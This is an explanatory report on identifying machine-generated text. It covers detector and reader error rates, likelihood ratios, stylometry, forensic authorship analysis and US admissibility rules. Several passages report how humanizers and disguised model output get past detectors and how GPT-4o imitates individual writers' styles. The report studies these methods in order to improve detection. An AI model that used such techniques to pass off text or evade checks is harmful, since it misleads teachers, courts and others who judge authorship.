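Most experiments use a base rate of 50%, where even a mediocre reader's accusations are right more often than not. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) write in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that academic misconduct findings must meet the balance of probabilities, meaning the accusation must be more likely true than false. That requires a likelihood ratio above 9 when the base rate is 10%, and above 99 when it is 1%. None of the readers in the table reaches 99.

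The ratios may also be lower for other kinds of text. If the frequent users mislabelled 10% of second-language students' essays instead of 3.3%, about half of their accusations would be correct at a base rate of 10%, down from three quarters.

### How much a perfect record proves

The majority vote of the five frequent users caught 149 of 150 machine articles and mislabelled none of the 150 human ones. Zero errors on 150 human texts don't prove that the false positive rate is zero, so they don't justify treating the likelihood ratio as infinite or every accusation as certain.

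A panel that wrongly accused 2% of human-written texts would have about a 5% chance of accusing none of 150, since 0.98^150 is about 0.05, so 2% is the 95% upper bound on the panel's false positive rate. At that bound, its likelihood ratio is about 50, and a lower false positive rate would make it higher. Its accusations would therefore be right at least about 85% of the time if 10% of the texts were machine generated, and at least about 34% of the time if 1% were.

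The panel may be much better than that. For 95% of its accusations to be correct when 10% of texts are machine generated, it would have to flag machine texts at 171 times the rate it flags human texts. To show that it does, researchers would need it to judge about 515 human texts without a false accusation. At the pace of the original five judges, that would take each judge more than 50 hours, not counting the machine texts.

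### Why several readers are not several witnesses

If two frequent users separately call a text machine generated, their ratios can be multiplied only if they make their mistakes independently, so that one reader's false accusation of an honest writer doesn't make the other's more likely. In that case, two ratios of 28 make about 790, which would raise the probability that the accusation is correct from a base rate of 10% to 99%. But if the second reader also mislabels half of the human texts that the first mislabels, they would both be wrong about the same 1.7% or so of human texts. The combined ratio would then be about 52, and the accusation would be right about 85% of the time.

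Readers often rely on the same cues, as Jakesch and colleagues found with online profiles, so some honest writers will seem like machines to most readers. Agreement among inexperienced readers also adds little evidence. Five of them are only about 1.5 times as likely to all accuse a machine-generated text as a human-written one, even if their errors are unrelated.

A frequent user's judgment that a text is human is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.3% divided by 96.7%, or about 0.08. If another frequent user calls the same text machine generated, the combined ratio is about 2, compared with 28 for the accusation alone. An editor who asks colleagues until one of them agrees, and reports only that opinion, leaves out evidence that would have removed most of the suspicion.

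Agreement from a colleague who already knows about the suspicion is even weaker evidence. If she would have agreed regardless of the text, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the accusation is correct.

Discussion can make people more accurate. In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, groups identified machine-generated paragraphs significantly better than individuals did. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, participants worked on 14 articles, each with two human paragraphs and one from GPT-2 or GPT-3.5. They worked alone first and then in groups, so some of the gain may come from practice. A verdict reached through discussion is a single verdict with its own error rates, even if everyone in the group agrees.

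Bassett and colleagues describe the same problem in university investigations. After a detector flags an essay, staff look for stock phrases, run other detectors, or compare the essay with a chatbot's answer to the same question. If the detector flagged the essay because its prose is formulaic, a teacher who then notices formulaic prose has found no new evidence. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement among detectors to agreement among phrenologists.

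Detectors' errors overlap only in part, so that comparison goes too far. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, each on abstracts rewritten by a different model, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. At least one of the 23 flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The figure would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors were unrelated and 1% if they were identical. Agreement between two detectors is therefore some extra evidence, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Accusing an author whenever any one of the 23 flags a text would wrongly accuse about one honest author in eight.

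Bassett and colleagues also dismiss confessions, arguing that a student's admission after a flag doesn't validate the detector, just as a lucky horoscope doesn't validate astrology. They are right about the detector, because cases that end in denial stay unresolved, so nobody can count its errors. But an admission is still evidence about the student who makes it, though it is weaker evidence if the student confessed under pressure.

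### The strangest essay in the pile

In laboratory studies, judges give a verdict on every text, and researchers score every verdict. A teacher with 30 essays may instead accuse only the student whose essay stands out most. One essay will stand out most even if every student wrote their own, in which case the accusation is wrong however skilled the teacher is.

Suppose that exactly one of the 30 essays is machine generated. A teacher who picks one at random would find it 3% of the time. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a teacher as good as the average lecturer in *DEDICAITE* (a d′ of 0.8) would find it about 13% of the time, and a typical frequent user (a d′ of 2.6) about 70% of the time. These chances are lower than the same people's accuracy in experiments suggests, because the machine essay has to look more machine-like than all 29 others.

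A teacher who accuses only when she is convinced can still accuse honest students. With a false positive rate of 3.3%, she has about a 64% chance of accusing at least one person in an honest class of 30, and that chance rises with every assignment she marks. She would also be counting the same evidence twice if she used an essay's strangeness first to decide that the student is a likely cheat and then to confirm it.

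### Detectors by the same measure

Software can be much better than people at this, and researchers can test it on far more texts. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the machine articles and mislabelled 3 of the 150 human ones, or 2%. That ratio of 49 is about the same as the lowest plausible figure for the panel. GPTZero, also a commercial detector, mislabelled only one human article but caught just 46.7% of the articles that o1-Pro had disguised. In *TURING*, two detectors were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for people. If the errors fell evenly on human and machine texts, the ratios would be about 7 for the software and 1.4 for people.

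A detector's error rates depend on its threshold, the score above which it labels a text machine generated. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, therefore compared detectors under a "policy cap". An institution sets a maximum false positive rate, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within it, and compares how much machine text each one misses. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no conflict of interest, used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, from résumés to restaurant reviews, and had four models write matching versions.

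When false positives were capped at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the machine text. Under the strictest cap, 0.01%, it missed about 1% of the text from most of the models, whereas GPTZero and OriginalityAI did poorly until the cap was raised to 1%. An older free detector was useless under any cap, and at a middle threshold it flagged 95% of the human passages. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine texts through a humanizer, GPTZero missed half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught almost all the longer texts.

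With 1,992 human passages, a false positive cap of 0.01% allows no errors, since a single error is 0.05%. By the same reasoning as for the panel, a perfect record on that many texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.15%. Pangram's ratio is then at least about 650, and its flags would be right at least 87% of the time even if only 1% of texts were machine generated. Much of its advantage over the panel, whose ratio is at least 50, comes from the number of human texts in the test, 1,992 against 150. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring, which makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new texts.

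Small errors in a vendor's claimed false positive rate can greatly change how likely a flag is to be correct. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports GPTZero's claim of a 0.08% false positive rate, while Jabarian and Imas measured about 0.7%. If 1% of texts were machine generated and the detector caught 98% of them, about 92% of flags would be correct at the claimed rate and about 58% at the measured rate.

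### Tests from 2026

Nakajima and Mizuno ran the most informative independent test of 2026, using abstracts that *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 of them. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and its true false-positive rate is very probably below 0.11%. But it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose vocabulary differs sharply from that of its predecessors.

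A flag is therefore strong evidence in either case. Even for Muse-Glimmer, and with a false positive rate of 0.11%, Pangram is about 180 times as likely to flag a machine text as a human one, so a flag raises a 10% chance that a text was machine generated to 95%. A verdict of "human" is very weak evidence. If all the machine texts in a pool came from Muse-Glimmer, that verdict would lower the chance only from 10% to 8%. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, so its successor needs its own test.

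Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, compared 16 detectors, including their own, on 5,000 texts. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, theirs caught 63.8% of the machine texts, and twelve of the others caught a third or less. They also show that a detector can do much worse in later studies than in its original paper. The original paper on Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, reported a 0.99 chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Later studies by other researchers put that chance at 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5.

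Smaller tests need the same caution as the panel's perfect record. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts, but the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Desai and colleagues found no false positives for Pangram among 9,687 human texts, which lowers the upper limit to 0.03%. One member of Desai's team works for Pangram, but the Japanese result agrees closely with theirs.

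Someone who uses the first detector a search turns up may get a much worse one. The Authors Guild's *Can AI detectors be trusted* describes a tool, Sidekicker.ai, that rated every article tested as 71 to 100% AI-written, although the articles were published years before the technology existed. If a detector flags everything, its flags have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they are no evidence that a text was machine generated.

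### People and software together

Kalashnikova and colleagues argue that the gap between people and detectors is a reason to combine them. Separate accuracy figures can't show whether the combination works, and the few experiments have had mixed results. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that untrained readers' accuracy rose from 54% to 72% when they used GLTR, a program that highlights how predictable each word of a text is. GLTR gave readers evidence to weigh, whereas the made-up detector in the experiment by Du and colleagues gave teachers a score, which changed how they saw the whole paper.

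People can also make an accurate detector's results worse by resisting its verdicts. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors because they don't want to accuse* reports an experiment in which this happened with a lie detector. The researchers suggest that participants overrated their own ability and hesitated to accuse anyone. The task was hypothetical and concerned lies, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that a human check does not necessarily make an accusation safer.

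If a detector flags 64% of machine texts and 1% of human texts, a ratio of 64, and 10% of essays are machine-written, a flag is right about 88% of the time. If a lecturer of average ability reads a flagged essay without knowing the score and also suspects a machine, the probability that a machine wrote it rises to about 94%, but if she thinks a student wrote it, the probability falls to about 81%. These figures assume that the lecturer and the detector make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to formulaic prose. A lecturer who sees the score first may simply repeat it, in which case her agreement adds no evidence and the probability should stay at about 88%.

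In practice, people often check a text only after a detector has flagged it. The University of Kentucky's CELT, which advises the university's teachers and recommends against using detectors for assessment, warns of a "scrutiny asymmetry effect", in which staff examine some students' work closely and never look at the rest. A frequent user who read every essay without seeing the detector's scores would add more than one who read only the flagged essays, particularly on text from models that the detector tends to miss.

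### What is the base rate?

All of these calculations need a base rate, and the published estimates are rough. Nakajima and Mizuno cite one study that found language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024. Another estimated that models had been used on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and on about 40% for some combinations of country and field. These estimates cover any text that a model changed, including mixed text, so they probably overstate how many papers a model wrote outright. They are also two years old.

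Institutions that screen submissions produce figures of a different kind. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, 18.4% of the total, after running them through Pangram. The share that a detector flags is not the base rate, because it leaves out the machine texts that the detector misses and includes the human texts that it flags. The correction is

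base rate = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

If Pangram caught machine-written papers as often as it caught GPT-5's abstracts, a flag rate of 18.4% would mean a base rate of about 20%. If it caught them only as often as Muse-Glimmer's, the base rate would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, since authors use many models. When a detector produces very few false positives, the share of papers it flags is best read as a minimum for the base rate.

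For student work, any estimate of the base rate made with detectors depends on whether "mixed" verdicts count as AI use. Counting them greatly increased the false positives in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. The base rate is even harder to estimate for coursework, because it may be close to zero in a supervised exam and very high for a take-home essay that a chatbot can answer in seconds. Estimates of the base rate for biomedical abstracts range from 13.5% to 40%. With a frequent user's likelihood ratio of 14, the chance that an accusation is correct is 68% at the lower base rate and 90% at the higher one.

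## Can the methods of forensic linguistics tell a machine from a person?

Forensic linguists, who analyse language for legal purposes, usually compare a disputed text with writing whose author they know, whereas readers and detectors usually judge a text on its own. Comparison can work well for choosing between a few people, but it works much less well when one candidate is a language model. Comparing the text with the accused person's earlier writing is more promising. Nobody appears to have tested how accurately practising forensic linguists recognise machine-generated text.

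### Attributing a text to a person

*The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Grant, 2022) describes a typical case, in which the police have a disputed text and a short list of people who could have written it. The linguist collects known writings by each candidate and looks for features that differ between candidates but stay fairly constant within each one's writing, such as spellings, punctuation or favourite phrases. She then gives an opinion on whose writing best matches the disputed text. That opinion depends on the list, and the police must show that nobody else could have written the text.

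With only one candidate, the linguist must decide whether that person wrote the text, which is harder than choosing among several candidates. Grant points out that there is no principled way to measure how far apart two styles are, and no threshold that separates "same author" from "different author". The linguist must also assume that the known writings are typical of the candidate. Grant calls this "an assumption without foundation", although a larger and more varied set of writings makes it safer.

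Linguists who take a qualitative approach read closely for such features and explain what they mean. Selznick (2024), in *Forensic Linguistics*, illustrates this with a ransom note from the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby. The writer spelled "good" as "gut", wrote "anyding" for "anything" and put the dollar sign after the number, all of which suggest a German speaker. But the writer also used English word order, and misspelled "where" and "police" while getting "signature" and "indication" right, so the writer could have faked the mistakes. Selznick thinks two linguists could reasonably reach opposite tentative conclusions from this note.

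Close reading can also expose an imitation. After murdering his wife Debbie, Jamie Starbuck sent emails in her name for almost three years and copied her habit of using semicolons. Linguists noticed that he and Debbie used them for different grammatical purposes, as Zeng and Nini (2026) recount in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*.

The computational approach, or stylometry, counts features instead. One well-known measure, Burrows' Delta, uses very common words such as "of" and "the", which people choose with little thought. For each word, a program calculates how many standard deviations a text's usage lies from the average in a reference collection (its z-score), then averages the gaps between the disputed text and a candidate's known writing:

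Δ = (1/n) · Σ |z(disputed) − z(known)|

Here n is the number of words counted. Suppose "of" makes up 3% of the words in an average text, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If it makes up 4% of the disputed text and 3.5% of a candidate's writing, the z-scores are 2 and 1, so the gap for this word is 1. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. Selznick cites a comparison of 39 computational tests in which a weighted combination told two possible authors apart with up to 97% accuracy when the samples were long enough.

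A best match may still be a poor one, so many researchers express the result as a likelihood ratio. The evidence is now the resemblance between two sets of texts rather than a reader's verdict:

likelihood ratio = P(resemblance | the candidate wrote it) ÷ P(resemblance | someone else did)

The rarer a shared writing habit is, the more it raises the likelihood ratio. Authorship software usually produces a similarity score, which researchers must convert into a likelihood ratio by checking how often such scores occur for pairs of texts by the same author and by different authors. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), no current method gives a well-calibrated ratio without this step.

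A forensic method can be quantitative and still be unreliable. In 1991, defence teams in Britain and Ireland began winning cases with CUSUM, a technique that plotted sentence length against the number of short words to find passages by a second author. According to Grant, at least five academic studies had discredited it by 1994. He thinks researchers should test a method on texts of known origin that closely resemble those in the case.

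### When one candidate is a machine

If a university asks a linguist whether a student or ChatGPT wrote an essay, she needs known writings by both to compare it with. She can give ChatGPT the essay question, but the results show only how one version of the model answered one prompt. The student might have asked for short sentences and a few mistakes, or supplied an old essay to imitate. The company may also have replaced the model since the essay was written, and newer versions can write quite differently, as Meta's Muse-Glimmer does from its predecessors.

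*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) sets out a formal test of whether one named model produced a text. To protect the accused, the test starts by assuming that the model did not write the text. It requires access to the model's inner workings. A negative result for ChatGPT, for example, would not rule out a person, Claude, Gemini or any of the many openly available models.

A positive result has a different weakness. A close match with ChatGPT's writing cannot show who used the program, because millions of people use it, whereas a close match with Debbie Starbuck's writing would have pointed to one woman. If a model polished the student's own draft, there is also no simple answer to which of the two wrote the essay.

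Selznick compares authorship evidence with blood types. A rare blood type does not have to be unique to be useful if only one of three suspects has it. This reasoning is harder to apply when one of the possible authors is a language model, because its writing style can change.

### What stylometry finds in machine text

The wording of machine text still contains evidence of its origin. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, reviews several recent findings. O'Sullivan used Burrows' Delta on creative writing and found that human and machine texts formed separate groups. Przystalski and colleagues distinguished short human texts from GPT-4's with almost 98% accuracy, partly because the model's grammar was more standardised. In an earlier study, Mikros had GPT-4o imitate literary authors. Its imitations of each author resembled one another but remained distinguishable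 from the author's real work.

Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's emails, text messages and tweets had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the human writing they imitated. Shan and colleagues had already measured this greater variety in other models' writing. It is of little use for identifying mixed text, because a model's editing adds little variety.

Some of these differences may not last. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, warn that methods relying on features of particular models work less well on text from unfamiliar models. Mikros believes that newer models are moving closer to human style, but the experiment he cites, by Zaitsu and colleagues, gives little support for this.

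### Does idiolect survive?

Much authorship analysis assumes that each person has an idiolect, a fairly stable and distinctive way of using language. Mikros explains one theory of why, in which people store ready-made chunks of language, from word endings to whole phrases, and produce the most familiar ones automatically. Each person's stock differs because each has heard and read different things. A combination of items may be distinctive even though a single item rarely is. Twelve items, including "at any rate" and "presumably", together linked the anonymous manifesto of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, to his other writings.

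Linguists have not proved that every idiolect, a person's individual way of using language, is unique, and a person's style also changes with the topic, genre and reader. But an analyst choosing among a few possible authors doesn't need uniqueness, so idiolect has been a useful assumption without that proof.

Identifying an author by personal style does not carry over well to a language model. A model has habits, but they appear in the text it writes for all its users, and it can drop some of them when asked. Its style is therefore more like a register, the shared language of a profession or setting, which linguists can also recognise. When Malcolm Coulthard examined the confession that had helped convict Derek Bentley, he found that the phrase "I then" was typical of police statements, whereas ordinary speakers usually said "then I". This indicated that the words were not all Bentley's own,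 but it could not identify an individual officer.

Grant classes recognizing a register as profiling, which investigators can use to narrow a search but which he says most jurisdictions would never admit as evidence. Deciding that a text "sounds like ChatGPT" is closer to profiling than to attributing a letter to one of three suspects.

Idiolect remains useful for testing whether a particular person wrote a disputed text. If models cannot reproduce that person's language habits, then finding those habits throughout the text is evidence that the person wrote it.

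### Comparing the text with the author's own writing

Emily, a first-year student in London, used forensic linguistics to clear her name in 2023, according to her barrister's account, *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* (Sokol, 2023). She had received zero for a 1,300-word essay after Turnitin's detector rated 64% of it as AI-generated. Andrea Nini, a forensic linguist at Manchester, compared the essay with samples of her writing and concluded that the similarities were 178 times more likely if Emily had written the essay than if she had not. The university dropped the case within days of receiving his report.

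A ratio of 178 is strong evidence. Even if the panel had been 90% sure that Emily had not written the essay, this ratio should have made it about 95% sure that she had. But the ratio depends on who else might have written the essay, and Sokol's article does not say which alternatives Nini considered. In the following invented example, an essay resembles a student's earlier work to a degree found in 20% of comparisons between two of her own essays.

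| Alternative writer | Chance of so close a resemblance | Likelihood ratio in the student's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 0.5% | 40 |
| A model given only the essay question | 0.1% | 200 |
| A model told to imitate her earlier essays | 5% | 4 |

The last row matters most if the student is suspected of hiding her use of a model. To test how well a model can imitate a private individual, Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that style, using four kinds of prompt. Six authorship programs then compared the results with the person's known writing. In nearly all conditions, the programs' results indicated on average that the person had not written the imitations. Elaborate prompts worked no better than a one-sentence request.

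Thompson and Ishihara got a similar result when ChatGPT imitated 50 Amazon reviewers after seeing a sample of each one's writing. ChatGPT often reverted to words that it tends to use.

These experiments show that a simple attempt at imitation usually fails, but they don't show that a determined one would fail too. Zeng and Nini used one model from 2024 and a single source text for each kind of writing. They did not retrain the model on a person's work, a method that Mikros says can produce convincing imitations. The programs were least confident about emails, the most formal writing in the test, and an earlier study they cite found that models could imitate the style of academic essays. A student's essay may therefore be easier to imitate than her tweets.

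### What a mismatch shows

If a disputed essay does not resemble the student's earlier work, the likelihood ratio falls below 1, which is evidence that someone or something else chose the words. It does not show that a machine did, because a tutor who rewrote paragraphs, a professional editor, a translator or a paid ghostwriter could produce the same result. Some of these breach university rules and others may not.

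The student may also have written this essay differently from earlier work. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) used Amazon reviews to study comparisons in which the disputed and known texts cover different topics, such as beauty products and films. It found that a test that ignores this mismatch can mislead a court. A linguist who compares a philosophy essay with old lab reports would need to know how often her method wrongly rejects such a pair when the same person wrote both.

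Earlier writing suitable for comparison is also becoming harder to find. A student who started university at 18 in autumn 2026 was about 14 when ChatGPT appeared. Essays she has written at home since then might include a model's wording, and work from supervised exams is shorter, hastier and less polished than coursework.

One of Zeng and Nini's results suggests that programs may reject a machine's imitation of a writer more readily than another person's writing. On emails, a program called LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations 69% more often than messages written by other people. Since it can't have rejected more than 100% of the imitations, it must have wrongly accepted at least 40% of the other people's emails. Zeng and Nini suggest that such programs may partly be responding to general signs of machine writing. If so, a rejection could be somewhat stronger evidence of a machine than of a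 ghostwriter, but nobody has measured by how much.

When an essay differs from a student's other work, a linguist can narrow down the explanations by also comparing it with machine answers to the same question. The essay is more suspicious if it closely resembles those answers. Mikros recommends treating a model's involvement as a separate hypothesis, testing methods on texts of the same genre, and reporting degrees of involvement instead of a yes or no.

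### No test of practising forensic linguists

No black-box study appears to have tested how well practising forensic linguists identify machine-generated text. Such a study would give them texts whose origin the researchers know and count their errors. Without one, the linguists' true and false positive rates are unknown, and so is the likelihood ratio of their verdicts.

The closest studies tested other people or software, not forensic linguists. Despite its title, *Can AI fool a forensic linguist?* (2025) examines whether GPT-4o's imitations deceive authorship analysis software. Casal and Kessler tested linguists who were journal reviewers, not forensic examiners. Lancaster University's *Text editions* page describes a quiz on hotel reviews that anyone can take. By July 2026, it had 7,066 scored responses, with an average accuracy of 64.8%.

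Researchers can reasonably test a method without testing the people who use it when the method is a program with fixed settings, which should give the same answer whoever runs it. LambdaG, for example, estimates how probable a text's grammatical patterns are for one author compared with other people. Stafford (2026), in *Back-to-basics approach can match or outperform AI in language analysis*, reports that it matched or beat leading AI systems at identifying authors on most of the collections tested. In a qualitative analysis, however, the linguist decides which features matter and what they mean, so testing the method means testing her judgment. Selznick quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solan's view that the more intuitive experts are "not provably less reliable" than those who use algorithms, but without error rates for both groups, nobody can prove that they are equally reliable either.

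A study of how reliably forensic linguists can tell machine text from human text would be feasible, though laborious. To show with 95% confidence that their false positive rate is below 1%, linguists would have to judge about 300 human texts without mistaking any for machine text. The study would also need texts that mix human and machine writing, current models, and cases with and without the named author's earlier writing.

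The University of Manchester's Forensic Language Analysis Lab, whose team includes Nini, offers to analyse whether AI or a particular person wrote a disputed text. It has done this for students accused of using AI.

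## What must expert evidence show before a court admits it?

Before a linguist can testify in a US court about who or what wrote a text, a judge must decide whether her method is reliable enough for a jury to hear her opinion. No federal rule deals specifically with opinions about authorship, so judges apply the general law on expert witnesses, most of which developed through disputes unrelated to language.

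### The judge as gatekeeper

Ordinary witnesses tell a court what they saw or heard. An expert may also give an opinion, for example that a brake failed because of a faulty part. Jurors usually can't check such an opinion, and cross-examination helps them only if the opposing lawyer can find the flaw and explain it. The judge can therefore keep an unreliable opinion from the jury, often at a hearing before the trial. The judge does not decide at that stage whether the expert is right, so an admitted opinion may still be wrong, and jurors are free to reject it.

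American courts long relied on *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. The defendant offered the result of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The trial judge refused to hear it, and an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the refusal because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. General acceptance is the Frye test's only requirement. The test keeps out new methods until other specialists are convinced, but it does little to keep out a method that a whole profession accepts and nobody has tested. According to Selznick, the states that still use it include Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington.

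The Supreme Court dropped Frye for the federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, claiming that it had caused their sons' birth defects. Lower courts had rejected their experts, who had reanalysed published studies in a way that other scientists did not generally accept. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer a precondition, and that judges had to assess reliability themselves. It suggested five questions:

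- Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, and has it appeared in print?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how practitioners use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community accept it?

The families won this ruling but still lost their case, because the appeals court applied the new test in 1995 and excluded their experts again.

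Voiceprints, which are graphs of the sound of a person's voice, show how the questions work. Several courts admitted voiceprint identifications in the 1970s. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge in Texas applied the Daubert questions and found that the method could not distinguish variation within one person's speech from differences between two people's speech. Error rates also depended heavily on the recording and the examiner, and scientists did not accept the technique. Selznick reports that courts became much less willing to admit such evidence.

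### Experts who rely on experience

It was unclear at first whether Daubert applied to experts who were not scientists. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a tyre blowout that killed a passenger. An analyst examined the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that a defect caused the blowout. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge's duty to check reliability covers every kind of expert, and upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the analyst's testimony.

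The Court also let judges choose which questions suit the witness. In an example that Selznick quotes from another case, nobody expects an estate agent to publish a method of valuing houses. For a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, the judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept how she prepared. But the Court added that a judge may sometimes ask how often a method based on experience has produced wrong results, so an expert cannot avoid questions about error by saying that her skill is not a science.

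Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert evidence only if the judge abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore rule differently on the same kind of expert, and both rulings can stand.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. Since an amendment of December 2023, the party that calls the expert, the proponent, must show that it is more likely than not that

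- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last three requirements have been in the rule since 2000. But many courts had treated them as points for the jury to weigh, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules. Suppose an expert has compared a disputed letter with only two of the accused person's emails. A judge might once have admitted her opinion and told the other side to bring up the small sample in cross-examination. Now the judge must first decide whether two emails are enough.

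In Rule 702, "more likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. It doesn't mean that a method qualifies if it is right 51% of the time, and the rule sets no maximum error rate.

Under the 2000 note to the rule, a witness who testifies from experience must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how she applied it reliably to the facts. The note also suggests asking whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations and whether she formed her opinion only for the lawsuit.

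A party cannot escape these requirements by presenting an expert as an ordinary witness. Under Rule 701, ordinary witnesses may give an opinion only if it is based on what they perceived, helps the court and does not depend on specialised knowledge. For example, a driver may say that another car was going too fast. A separate rule allows a woman to identify her brother's handwriting if she didn't learn to recognise it for the lawsuit.

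### Measuring an examiner's judgment

Fingerprint examiners look at two prints and judge whether the same finger made both, without following a formula from start to finish. Much of forensic science works this way. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, examined such methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council treated the examiner as a black box because nobody can inspect the steps by which she reaches a verdict. It concluded that only black-box studies, which count examiners' errors on samples of known origin, can establish the reliability of such a method, and it wanted more than one study, by separate groups. The council did not accept experience as a substitute. Examiners, like teachers who accuse students, rarely learn which of their verdicts were wrong.

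The advisers found two suitable studies of fingerprints. In one, run with the FBI, 169 examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 definite verdicts on prints from different people, or about 1 in 604. In the other, by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 in 995, or about 1 in 24. The advisers calculated 95% upper bounds on these error rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. The same kind of limit applies to the perfect record of the five frequent users. The advisers accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but wanted jurors to hear how often examiners make mistakes.

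They were less satisfied with firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge. Only one study met their standard. In it, 218 examiners gave 1,443 definite verdicts on samples from different guns, and 22 of those verdicts, or 1 in 66, were false matches. The examiners also answered "inconclusive" 735 times, and counting those answers as correct lowers the rate to 1 in 99. Casal and Kessler faced the same choice in their test of linguists, and scored "not sure" as wrong. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted such answers.

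The advisers' conclusions were not binding and met resistance. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt their recommendations on admissibility, and in 2021 the department disputed that black-box studies are the only way to validate a method. Ian Evett and other forensic scientists objected in 2017 that judging experts only by their error rates is too restrictive. They wanted experts to say how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another, as Nini did with his ratio of 178 in Emily's case. But an expert's ratio can be wrong, and checking it requires samples of known origin.

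Most judges have continued to admit fingerprint and firearms testimony, though some have restricted what firearms examiners may conclude. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, DC, allowed an examiner to say only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have told jurors without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could have said the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun.

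The advisers' argument also influenced the federal rules. The note to the 2023 amendment recommends that judges obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and that experts who use subjective methods avoid claiming certainty.

### What judges have let linguists say about authorship

Linguists often testify in American courts about translations, dialects or trademarks, but few published rulings address whether they may identify a text's author. In 2002, researchers found more than a hundred published opinions involving language experts, only two of which concerned authorship.

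The first was *United States v. Clifford*, from 1982, when Frye still applied. A federal judge excluded an early computational analysis, ruling that it was not advanced enough. The appeals court then allowed the jury to consider similarities between the disputed and known documents.

In the second, *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), the judge reached the compromise that later courts have copied. The government's witness was James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had compared the Unabomber's manifesto with Ted Kaczynski's letters. The judge let him describe similarities between the disputed writings and the defendant's, but not say who wrote the disputed ones. His field had no known error rate, recognised standards or system for accrediting experts. A year earlier, a judge in Massachusetts had put the same limit on a handwriting examiner in *United States v. Hines*.

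Selznick's article covers nine later rulings on authorship. Two courts excluded the linguist for reasons that had nothing to do with the discipline. In another case, Paul Ceglia's suit claiming a share of Facebook, a magistrate judge relied on a linguist's written statement before any trial. The remaining six decided what a linguist could say:

| Case | Dispute | What the linguist could say |
|---|---|---|
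| *McGuire* (New Jersey, 2011) | Murder, with an anonymous note blaming the victim's sister | A linguist for each side compared the note with the defendant's writing |
| *Fahlman* (California, 2012) | A contested will | The dead person had not written a key letter |
| *Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | A criminal prosecution | One linguist described similarities and another described differences, but the first could not name the author |
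| *Dutcher* (federal court, Utah, 2019) | A suit against a film company | No restrictions |
| *Masters* (California, 2019) | A prisoner's challenge to his conviction | The prisoner had more likely than not not written incriminating documents |
| *Kleiman* (federal court, Florida, 2020) | A suit over a bitcoin fortune | The disputed and known documents probably had the same author |

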